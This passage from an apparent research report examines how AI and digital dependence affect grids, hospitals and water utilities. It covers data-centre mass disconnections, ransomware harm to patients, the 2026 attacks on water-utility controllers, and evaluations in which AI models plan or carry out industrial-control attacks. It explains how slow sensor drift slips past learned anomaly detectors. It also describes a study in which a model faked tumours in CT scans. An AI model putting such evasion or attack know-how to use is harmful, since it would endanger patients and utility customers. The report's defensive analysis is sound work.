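SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the UK and the EU attributed the December attack on Poland's grid to Russia's Federal Security Service. CERT Polska didn't attribute the attack on the smaller plant. The published accounts describe only digital action, so this was a cyber-physical attack rather than a hybrid one. The 2015 Ukrainian blackout was also a cyber-physical attack, but it affected customers much more.

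The attackers damaged ordinary controllers, and the operators lost contact with the farms without any AI failing. A similar loss of contact would stop a model that adjusts 30 small generators to balance a grid, so each generator needs a sensible default for when it is cut off. The Polish farms kept producing, which was right in a cold week when people needed power but could be wrong on a day when the grid has more power than it can use.

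### When data centres disconnect together

On 22 July 2026, an accidental equipment failure left the grid in northern Virginia with too much power. At 7:56 a.m., part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. Protective equipment disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second, as designed. Data centres in the area then switched to their backup generators without warning, which removed about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, says it was the biggest event of its kind it has experienced.

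Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, sets out the sequence, using preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion:

1. The line failed, and automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect it. Each attempt met the same fault.
2. Data centres monitor their supply and switch to backup when the voltage looks abnormal, to protect their computers. Within half a minute of the first fault, 2,970 MW had left.
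3. With so much demand gone, the voltage on the grid rose. More data centres treated the high voltage as abnormal, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW left.

The two waves add up to somewhat more than the total PJM and Dominion give, and the companies are still reviewing the event. Across PJM's territory, demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, a drop of nearly 4%. Generators were then producing more power than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092 hertz. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centres reconnected within half an hour.

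PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, but sensors recorded voltage disturbances along the eastern United States and as far away as Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). Spikes in voltage and frequency can damage equipment or make more of it disconnect. The latter happened on a small scale when a second wave of data centres disconnected.

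Each owner had a good reason to protect expensive computers, but many of them react to the same signal in the same way. They can therefore disconnect together, a common-cause failure that a planner might miss by counting them as separate customers. The N-1 rule covers the loss of a single line, but it is much less reassuring if that loss also removes thousands of megawatts of demand.

Forecasting how much power customers will want doesn't solve this, because it doesn't predict whether their equipment will stay connected. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that operators had not anticipated an earlier event either, in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid after a line fault. POWER Magazine reports that the customers' own equipment disconnected all of it. The voltage dipped briefly six times, and most of the demand disconnected on the third dip and stayed off for hours.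 A similar loss followed in February 2025. The July 2026 event was about two and a half times as large as either.

These figures cover data centres in general, and neither PJM nor NERC separates out those that run AI. AI matters here mainly because it increases the number and size of data centres. It could also make grid operators depend on data centres, which already depend on the grid. For example, a grid operator's outage detector running in a northern Virginia data centre would have relied on the building's backup generators during the disturbance it was supposed to monitor.

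The remedy is ride-through, which means that equipment stays connected during a short disturbance. Wind and solar farms once had the same weakness, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early." Owners may object that a deep voltage dip could interrupt their computing, so any rule has to define how deep and how long a dip they must tolerate. A grid reacts the same way to accidental and deliberate faults, so the rule would also limit the harm from sabotage.

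Six days before the July event, FERC had ordered NERC to write the first binding standards for these customers. The first phase covers matters such as connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. Minimum ride-through requirements are due in 2027. On 16 November, without waiting for them, PJM (2026) proposed its own rules to keep data centres connected. NERC also filed its proposal with FERC that month, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

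The NERC standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton's October report, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). The threshold spares small sites the paperwork, but it has the same flaw as the "low impact" grade for the grid's computer systems. Thirty data centres of 49 MW each would all fall below it, yet if they shared sensitive settings, they could together disconnect 1,470 MW of load, about as much as the grid lost in July 2024.

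## Healthcare: clinical AI, connected devices and the hospital as a building

Like the data centres in Virginia, a hospital switches to its own generators when the grid supply fails. Patient safety also depends on what else the staff need. To make clinical decisions, such as whom to treat first, doctors and nurses rely on connected devices, including monitors, scanners and drug pumps, and on electronic records of test results and allergies. These in turn rely on the building for power, cooling and communications.

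Most of the AI that researchers have counted supports clinical decisions and paperwork. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare and fewer than half to recommend treatments, while billing was the fastest-growing use.

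Note-taking AI, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, has also spread quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 hospitals that use Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic records. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had introduced such a tool or was introducing one. That is about 27% of all US hospitals, and the study didn't count tools at hospitals that don't use Epic. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market-research survey of 120 health systems in which 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Because a system with a single application counts towards that 75%, the figure is weak evidence of how much health systems depend on AI.

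In medical devices, AI reads images, as the colonoscopy software in Poland and Norway did. In the building, a model might forecast cooling demand or detect that a chiller is wearing out, but none of these surveys covers such uses. Building systems affect patients even without AI. The review *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* notes that computers run the lifts that carry patients and laboratory samples, and the ventilation that keeps operating rooms sterile.

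Chang and colleagues found that 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from the supplier of their record system. If one of those hospitals loses its record system, it will probably lose the models too.

### An evening without power or network

Hillmere's hospital has 30 patients in its emergency department at seven in the evening. In a hybrid attack, someone damages the building's power supply while an accomplice infects the hospital's network with ransomware, software that blocks access to computers until the victim pays.

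The generators start within ten seconds and supply the lights, ventilators and CT scanner, but not the cooling in the server room. Any server still running there overheats and shuts down at 8:30.

| AI function | What happens after 7 pm | What staff do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Stops, because it runs in a remote data centre | Write notes on paper |
| Deterioration score, the chance that a patient will soon become critically ill | Stops updating, but bedside tablets still show the score from 6:50 | Measure pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and add up points on a paper chart |
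| Scan triage, which moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list | Stops, because scans no longer leave the scanner | A radiologist walks to the scanner and reads every head scan there |
| Bed forecast | Runs on a local server with data from 7 pm, then stops at 8:30 | Someone visits each ward and counts the beds |
| Heart-trace reading inside a portable machine | Continues with current data, on battery | A doctor checks the printout, as on any other day |

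The stale outputs are more dangerous than the missing ones. At 6:50 a woman with an infection has an estimated 12% risk of deterioration. By 7:40 her blood pressure has dropped, but the tablet still shows the old estimate. A nurse will catch this by taking her blood pressure, unless the department is so busy that staff see patients with high scores first. The bed forecast still shows two free intensive-care beds, although both filled at 7:15.

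AI is only a small part of what staff lose in a hospital cyberattack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of real attacks, along with Reddit posts about them. In the studies, clinicians reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory, and ward staff were unlikely to discover an allergy missed at admission. In the posts, a blood test for heart attacks took four extra hours, radiographers couldn't check whether patients were allergic to the dye used in scans, and patients whose call alarms had failed got bells and whistles to call a nurse.

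Evidence about the building is weaker. According to a published study, a French hospital cancelled operations because its sterilisation service could no longer trace which instruments were safe to use. The accounts of failed door locks, paging and air conditioning come largely from Reddit. Some staff wrote that patients had died while they couldn't get through a door or reach a colleague. Nobody has published an investigation of those posts, so they are more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence of how often such failures happen.

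Restoring the computers creates another problem for the AI. If a nurse enters a blood pressure taken at 7:40 into the record at 11 pm and the record stamps it with the time of entry, the deterioration score treats the old measurement as new. A long outage leaves many such entries. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that resort to manual procedures after an attack use them for more than 24 days on average.

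### What digital failures have done to hospitals

The measured evidence comes only from digital failures, not hybrid attacks, and none of it separates the effects of losing AI from those of losing other systems.

The most widespread failure was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each machine in person. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the damage to hospitals remotely. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware, and they counted a disruption when the number of addresses that responded dropped well below its usual level. They also tested the connections through which hospitals share records.

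Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. Over half of the affected services were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or ones the researchers couldn't identify.

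The record-sharing connections averaged six failures a day in the two weeks before the update and had 128 the day it was released. But an unresponsive address doesn't prove that a doctor was unable to open a record, and Tully and colleagues didn't measure what happened to patients. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported on the day of the update that some hospitals had noticed little or no effect, while others had delayed or cancelled procedures.

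Ransomware attacks usually last longer, and researchers have measured patient deaths during them. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched attacks on US hospitals with claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to their abstract, as given in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients already admitted when it began.

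The second result is more convincing because it covers patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. A hospital under attack turns ambulances away, so the people it admits that week may be more or less ill than usual, but this doesn't affect who was admitted earlier. The working-paper version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and compares those hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local market. Its estimates are somewhat different, equivalent to about 8 or 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients already admitted, depending on the comparison group. The lower estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

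McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may have been so ill that the attack shortened their lives by only weeks, or the study may have been too small to detect a lasting effect. The increase in hospital deaths was larger in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption itself was causing deaths.

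A short attack may do much less harm than a long one. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that when the ransomware reached British hospitals in 2017, total admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%. It found no rise in mortality, but the attack ended in less than a day.

### When the patients go next door

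In May 2021 ransomware disabled four hospitals in San Diego for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared three four-week periods at two nearby emergency departments whose own computers worked normally.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
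| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan in suspected strokes (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 20 |

The staff handled twice as many strokes without longer waits for scans. Patients with less urgent problems waited longer, and more than twice as many gave up waiting. The study had no comparison region, and patient numbers stayed above their earlier level after the attack, so the ransomware may not explain the whole increase.

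It is less clear whether attacks increase deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which the share of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Few hospitals see many such patients in a month, so a few deaths can change that percentage a lot. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in mortality at neighbouring hospitals across all the attacks they studied. Both results could be right, because a delay of a few minutes matters far more in a cardiac arrest than in most admissions.

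The distance to the next hospital also matters when ambulances are diverted. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that the nearest unaffected hospital is four to seven times further away for an attacked rural hospital than for an urban one. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that the university's health system, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre, diverted ambulances for about two hours after an attack in October 2026. A small New Hampshire hospital had been diverting them since 9 November when *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (EMS1, 2026) appeared on 3 December, and by then a neighbouring hospital was also asking crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere.

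A hybrid attack could be much worse than the studies suggest because nearby hospitals may be less able to take patients from the hospitals attacked. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency patients who would otherwise have gone to attacked hospitals. If the physical half of a hybrid attack cuts power across the county, those nearby hospitals will also be running on generators, and if it injures people, they will already be full.

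### What investigators concluded about deaths

In 2020 ransomware froze servers at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city instead, where she died. The New York Times called hers "the first known death from a cyberattack", according to a Fortune (2020) article correcting the story. The prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, consulted doctors, ordered a minute-by-minute reconstruction and concluded that she would have died whichever hospital had admitted her. Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020) quotes him: "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome." Prosecutors told TechTarget that they had closed the negligent homicide investigation. Straw and colleagues (2026) still mention the original news reports in their introduction.

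A London case has much stronger support. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors. King's College Hospital investigated one patient's death and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) also cites nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, 170 of which harmed patients, mostly at the lowest level of severity.

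A mother sued Springhill Medical Center in Alabama over the death of her baby, who was born during a ransomware attack in 2019. She argued that failed electronics had kept the doctor from monitoring the baby properly. The hospital blamed the doctor, who denied doing any harm, according to the Associated Press' *Suit blames baby’s death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*. The two sides later reached a settlement, which doesn't establish what caused the death. This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* reports that they settled in April 2024 and that the mother later said the hospital hadn't paid.

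The small number of confirmed deaths is consistent with a rise of more than a third in hospital mortality. Suppose an attack raises deaths by 36%, so that 136 patients die instead of 100. For any one of the 136, the odds are nearly three to one that the patient would have died without the attack. An investigator who examines a single death can seldom rule that out, even if the attack killed 36 people.

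### AI that is absent and AI that is wrong

Hospitals already have many routines for catching mistakes, and most of them predate AI. They work unevenly against its failures.

| Failure | Existing check | When the check can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The score is missing | Routine measurements on a paper chart | Too few staff, or nobody remembers how to use the chart |
| The score is out of date | A nurse repeats the measurements | The screen doesn't show when the score was calculated |
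| The score is too high | A doctor examines the patient | Staff have had too many false alarms |
| The score is too low | Measurements at fixed intervals, and worried relatives | Staff check "low-risk" patients less often |
| The suggested dose is wrong | A pharmacist and a second nurse recalculate it | Both use the same wrong weight from the record |

Some clinical AI can fail without any obvious sign. If the scan triage at Hillmere stops while the rest of the network keeps working, the radiologist's list has no urgent flags, just as it would on a quiet evening. A radiologist reads every scan anyway, but this safeguard weakens if the hospital starts letting unflagged scans wait until morning because the triage has worked well.

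Checks on individual patients are better at catching an AI that overstates danger than one that understates it, because a false alarm usually leads to another test, which can expose the mistake, while false reassurance leads to no test. To catch an AI that understates danger, the hospital has to compare the AI's past answers with what later happened to patients. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored at least some models after introducing them, but only 58% monitored all or most.

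An outage can also prevent staff from checking an AI's output. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan would normally compare it with the patient's earlier scans, but in several of the attacks that Straw and colleagues reviewed, staff couldn't open those. Devices without AI can also mislead staff. In one unverified Reddit post, a member of staff described a monitor that had picked up the mother's heartbeat and displayed it as the baby's. Staff could catch that error by taking the mother's pulse by hand and comparing it with the rate on the monitor, but only if they had a reason to doubt the monitor.

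In 2019, a team led by Yisroel Mirsky at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that an attacker could deliberately produce false reassurance. The team trained a model to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the changes diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with a tumour removed to be healthy. When told that some scans had been altered, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added tumour and 87% of those with a tumour removed. A biopsy would normally expose an added tumour before surgery, but a patient whose tumour was removed from the scan would be sent home untreated.

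Image generators have improved greatly since then. Researchers have also built programs that look for altered scans, and scanners can digitally sign each image so that later changes are detectable. Real attackers have mostly used simpler methods. In the imaging cases that Straw and colleagues describe, criminals made scans unavailable or, at one US health network, leaked intimate pictures of breast cancer patients. Tampering would be harder to find, because a doctor who believes a false scan would not know to report it.

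## Industrial control and water: learned detectors, AI advisers and simple weaknesses

An operator at a waterworks often can't quickly check a doubtful reading in person, as a nurse can by taking a patient's pulse, because the tank may be miles from the control room and the pipes are underground. The operator has to rely on sensors, and one use of AI in such plants is to check whether their readings make sense.

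### From a prediction to an alarm

An anomaly detector looks for behaviour that differs from normal. A learned detector gets its picture of normal from a recording of the plant on ordinary days. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set out the steps that many of these detectors share:

1. A model predicts the next readings from recent ones.
2. The detector subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual.
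3. A formula combines the residuals from all the sensors into one score.
4. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose Hillmere's detector predicts the tank's level and inflow every minute. On ordinary days the level residual is typically about 1 cm and the inflow residual about 2 litres per second. A simplified version of the score that Shi and colleagues use would be:

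score = ½ × [(level residual ÷ 1 cm)² + (inflow residual ÷ 2 litres per second)²]

Dividing by the usual size makes a small surprise from a steady sensor count as much as a large one from a noisy sensor. The engineers set the threshold at 4.6, which only 1% of ordinary minutes exceeded. If the level reading jumps by 4 cm while the inflow is off by its usual 2 litres per second, the score is 8.5 and the alarm sounds.

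A slow change can get past this detector. Suppose a fault makes the level reading drift down by 1 mm a minute. The model predicts each reading from the previous few, which have already drifted, so the fault adds only about 1 mm to each residual and almost nothing to the score. The controller lets in more water to make up for the apparent drop. After eight hours the screen still shows about four metres, but the real level is 48 cm higher. Staff could find the fault by comparing the day's total inflow with the total outflow, which would show that the tank had gained more water than the level reading indicates.

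Maintenance causes the opposite mistake, a false alarm. If a crew closes the inlet valve at midday to replace a seal, the level drops in a way unlike any in the detector's training data. The alarm sounds just as it would if an intruder had closed the valve, because the detector receives the readings but not the work order. Hillmere could silence the detector during planned work, but would then miss any intruder who acted during that time. People can also misjudge the cause, as staff did at the Polish heating plant when they blamed a contractor for an attack.

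### A test on recordings from a small water plant

Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on recordings from several research sites, including a scaled-down water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. According to *SRLR* (2025), the plant's recording covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days during which researchers attacked the plant.

Each detector's threshold should have flagged about 1% of normal operating time. The researchers then tried a second version that relearned normal behavior every hour from a recent 12-hour stretch.

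| Detector | Attack time missed, fixed "normal" | Normal time flagged, fixed "normal" | Attack time missed, relearned "normal" | Normal time flagged, relearned "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 6.7% | 79.6% | 64.9% | 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 5.4% | 79.2% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| TranAD | 6.6% | 78.3% | 92.9% | 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 5.9% | 80.3% | 59.8% | 4.7% |
| GeCo | 31.2% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.2% |

Using a fixed model of normal behaviour, the first four detectors missed very little, but only because they were in alarm most of the time. An operator would have had about 19 hours of false alarms a day and would soon have switched the detector off. The plant's normal behaviour had shifted since the training week, though the researchers couldn't identify the physical cause. GeCo, which builds its own model of the process from normal operation, performed far better after the shift.

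Even GeCo's false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than it looks. Attacks took up about 12% of the test recording, but a real plant might have one hour of attack in a year. At its test rates, GeCo would flag about 41 minutes of that hour and 114 hours of normal operation, so less than 1% of its alarm time would coincide with an attack.

Relearning removed most of the false alarms but made the detectors miss far more attacks. One attack in the recording lasted ten hours and filled most of the 12-hour stretch of data from which the detectors relearned, so they began to treat it as normal. Shi and colleagues had added a safeguard that paused relearning when alarms were frequent, but this worked only for FuSAGNet and not for TranAD. A detector must adapt to a new pump but not to an attack, and the readings alone may not show which of the two caused a change.

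No single repair worked for all five detectors. NSIBF did better when the researchers kept its model of normal operation and adjusted only the alarm threshold. It then missed 29% of attack time and flagged 3.3% of normal time. GeCo did best with no changes. Shi and colleagues also devised a check that recommends relearning only when scores stay high for hours, and on average it beat both always relearning and never relearning. But they ran the check on complete recordings, so a control room can't yet use it live. It also worked poorly in a small trial on a plant that makes its product in short batches.

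These percentages refer to individual moments rather than whole attacks. A detector that flags only a third of an attack may still have alerted the operator in the first five minutes, which could be enough.

### From a simulator to a real plant

Engineers often test detectors on simulators, and the results can be much too optimistic. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

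The best neural network flagged slow sensor drift 100% of the time on the simulator but only 10% of the time on the real loop. The best of the older statistical methods caught it 100% of the time on both. The comparison slightly favours the older methods, since Blakely tested four of them and only two neural networks, and he didn't tune any detector to its plant. The two processes also differ in ways other than one being simulated and the other real. Still, a buyer could not have predicted the drop from the simulator results alone.

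The real loop ran steadily almost all the time, and its record contained no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects learned detectors to do better than the older methods at plants that often start, stop or switch products, because normal operation there is more complicated. He trained his detectors on every state in the record, since a detector trained only on the most common one flags the others. A plant that hasn't shut down for two years has no recent shutdown to train on, so its detector is likely to raise false alarms during the next one.

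One of the older methods misses stuck sensors because it measures how fast readings change. A stuck sensor's readings don't change at all, so the method rated stuck sensors as less suspicious than working ones. It would rate Hillmere's level sensor, stuck at 3.5 metres, as less suspicious than before the fault. Methods that compare a reading with its usual value caught stuck sensors easily, which is a good reason to combine detectors that measure different things.

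None of Blakely's disturbances adapted to the detectors, but an attacker who understands how a detector works may be able to keep its score below the threshold.

These results don't justify replacing learned detectors with fixed alarm limits. Blakely also tested an alarm that sounds when a reading leaves its allowed range. It never gave a false alarm, but it missed almost everything except the most extreme disturbances. A well-tested learned detector can catch disturbances that this alarm misses, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as proof that the plant is fine.

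### When an AI adviser repeats a wrong reading

Suppose Hillmere adds a language model that summarises the plant's condition for each new shift. The level sensor has been stuck at 3.5 metres for three hours, but the real level is 5.2 metres and rising. According to the summary, the tank is slightly low, the inlet valve is 70% open as expected, and evening demand probably explains both.

The summary is dangerous even though every sentence in it fits the data. A graph of the last three hours would show a perfectly flat line, which an experienced operator would find suspicious, but the summary reduces it to one number with a plausible explanation. The operator checks the control-room screen, which also shows 3.5 metres because it uses the same sensor. If the summary adds that the anomaly detector has found nothing, the operator has three reassuring signs that all depend on the same broken sensor.

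An AI agent that can change settings could make things worse by raising the set point to correct the "low" level, which would open the valve further. A more capable model might detect the flat line if it receives the full history, but it can't identify the error from the latest reading alone. The summary should therefore give the time of each reading, how long the value has stayed the same, and at least one measurement that doesn't depend on the same sensor.

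If all of this fails, the switch near the rim still closes the second valve, because it doesn't use the level sensor, the controller or the adviser. A petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia lost that kind of separation in the Triton case of 2017, when attackers reached its safety controllers. The process shut down when some of those controllers detected a fault, and nobody was hurt. But an intruder who controls both the process and its safety system can create a dangerous condition and also disable the equipment meant to end it. An AI agent with permission to change both systems would create the same weakness, even if the company installed it for good reasons.

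### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

In the summer of 2026, attackers interfered with controllers at water utilities across the United States. Federal agencies had already been following a related campaign, which FBI, CISA and others' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributed to Iran-linked groups. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) dates the start of that campaign to March or earlier.

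The new wave became public on 30 July. FBI and EPA's notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states within four days. The attackers had locked operators out of their controllers, so staff could not monitor the equipment and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities had flooding or lost water pressure, which is a health risk because low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

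In August CISA gave the first national count. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reports that the agency saw attacks on "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in July. CISA counted systems, not utilities as some headlines reported, and one utility can have several. The count covers all targeted systems, whether or not attackers damaged them. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) adds that the attacks reached at least 12 states, including 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and that CISA knew of no significant disruption.

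People affected by the flooding and boil-water notices may consider them significant. The reported effects were local, though, so the disruption can still be described as not significant if "significant" means a long or widespread loss of water. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) also describes the disruption as limited.

TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes responsibility for the July wave as uncertain, but notes reports pointing to an Iranian group. The published accounts describe only digital action, so the attacks were cyber-physical but not hybrid.

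The harm at each site depended partly on what the controller did, and losing one that ran a pump was more serious than losing one that only reported readings. The FBI and EPA found that the harm also depended on whether staff could switch to manual operation, which they urge utilities to practise. The dependence test gives the same result for an ordinary controller as for an AI system, because a town that can run its pumps by hand has time to repair either one.

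Many sites also shared a weakness. The FBI and EPA warn that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several customers, so an attacker who succeeded at one could do the same at others. NERC was worried about this kind of shared flaw on the power grid.

### AI-generated scripts

On 19 August, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced a joint advisory with four other federal bodies. It warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of industrial controllers. The targets included the water, energy, chemical, food and manufacturing sectors.

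NSA, CISA and others (2026) judged that the attackers were mainly studying their targets and improving their methods so they could cause disruption later. The scripts exploited known weaknesses. The advisory lists interference with safety interlocks and emergency shutdowns among the possible consequences, but it doesn't report any such interference.

The agencies believe AI greatly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs, and specialists who spoke to Sabin broadly agreed. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its technical manuals before targeting it. That effort gave small utilities some protection. A town of 3,000 people is hardly worth the trouble if a skilled person needs two weeks to learn how to attack an unfamiliar controller, but if AI cuts that to an afternoon, the town can become a target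 simply because it is easy to reach.

Operators may also be adding to attackers' knowledge. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky believes industrial firms are putting their technical problems into public AI models, and that somebody will eventually use this knowledge against them. The risk depends on whether the AI companies keep the questions and train on them, so operators have reason to check their contracts, but the report isn't evidence of a present danger.

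### How well can AI models plan an attack?

Frenos, an industrial security vendor, tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported the results in October. The models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps towards a set goal. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

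| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which makes it harder for its maker to prevent misuse. The best open-weight models were far behind the leaders in this test, so defenders may have some time before this planning ability is freely available.

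Frenos withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the test or find out why models of supposedly similar ability scored so differently. Some models may have refused to help rather than tried and failed. The company also benefits if utilities are worried. The test measured plans, which leave out much of what can go wrong at a real site. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better supporting software could have raised the scores.

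Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes another test, in which AI models went beyond planning and moved physical equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios at an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services too, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, found a similar trend. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, researchers tested seven models on a simulated office network and a simulated industrial system. The models' performance kept improving with more computing power and showed no sign of levelling off.

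A laboratory has no night-shift operators to notice something odd, and no 20-year-old controller that behaves differently from its manual. Even so, these tests make it hard to argue that industrial equipment is too obscure for AI to handle.

### Weaknesses that were already there

Sceptics accept that AI helps attackers but object to treating the water attacks as an AI problem. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld, "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there." *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes controllers connected to the internet without a firewall. SecureWorld adds that many had weak or default passwords.

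The sceptics are right that the failure lay in exposed connections. None of the official accounts describes an attack on a utility's own AI, and the AI in the August advisory belonged to the attackers. Closing the connections would have stopped them, just as it would have stopped a skilled human working without AI. CISA warns that even well-run utilities should look for unrecorded connections installed by contractors.

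These weaknesses have lasted for years partly because small utilities have little money and few staff. Sabin also reports that under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that the attacks have increased support for stricter oversight and more funding.

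A learned detector would have been a poor substitute for these basic repairs. When attackers lock a utility out of its controller, staff can already tell that something is wrong, and the detector may lose its data at the same moment. The FBI and EPA also report a subtler case, in which one organisation noticed that the control programs at several of its sites differed and found that somebody had altered them. Their notice does not mention any use of AI in finding the changes. Any utility that keeps a trusted copy of its programs can check for changes by comparing them with that copy.

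But the attacks are little evidence of how a plant that depends on AI would fare, because many of the victims may have had no AI worth attacking. New AI products could also lead utilities to connect controllers to the internet again. A utility that has just taken its controllers off the internet could reconnect one by installing a device whose built-in AI needs a connection.

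## What makes a failure mode unforeseen

The weak passwords behind the 2026 water attacks surprised nobody who works in security. When a failure does surprise the people responsible, they often say that nobody could have foreseen it. Whether that is true depends on what they failed to foresee and who else knew about it.

### Fault, failure mode, hazard and vulnerability

Engineers have separate words for a cause, for the way something breaks, and for the danger that results. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define several of them for computer systems. A hazard, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), is a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate. All four terms apply to Hillmere's level sensor:

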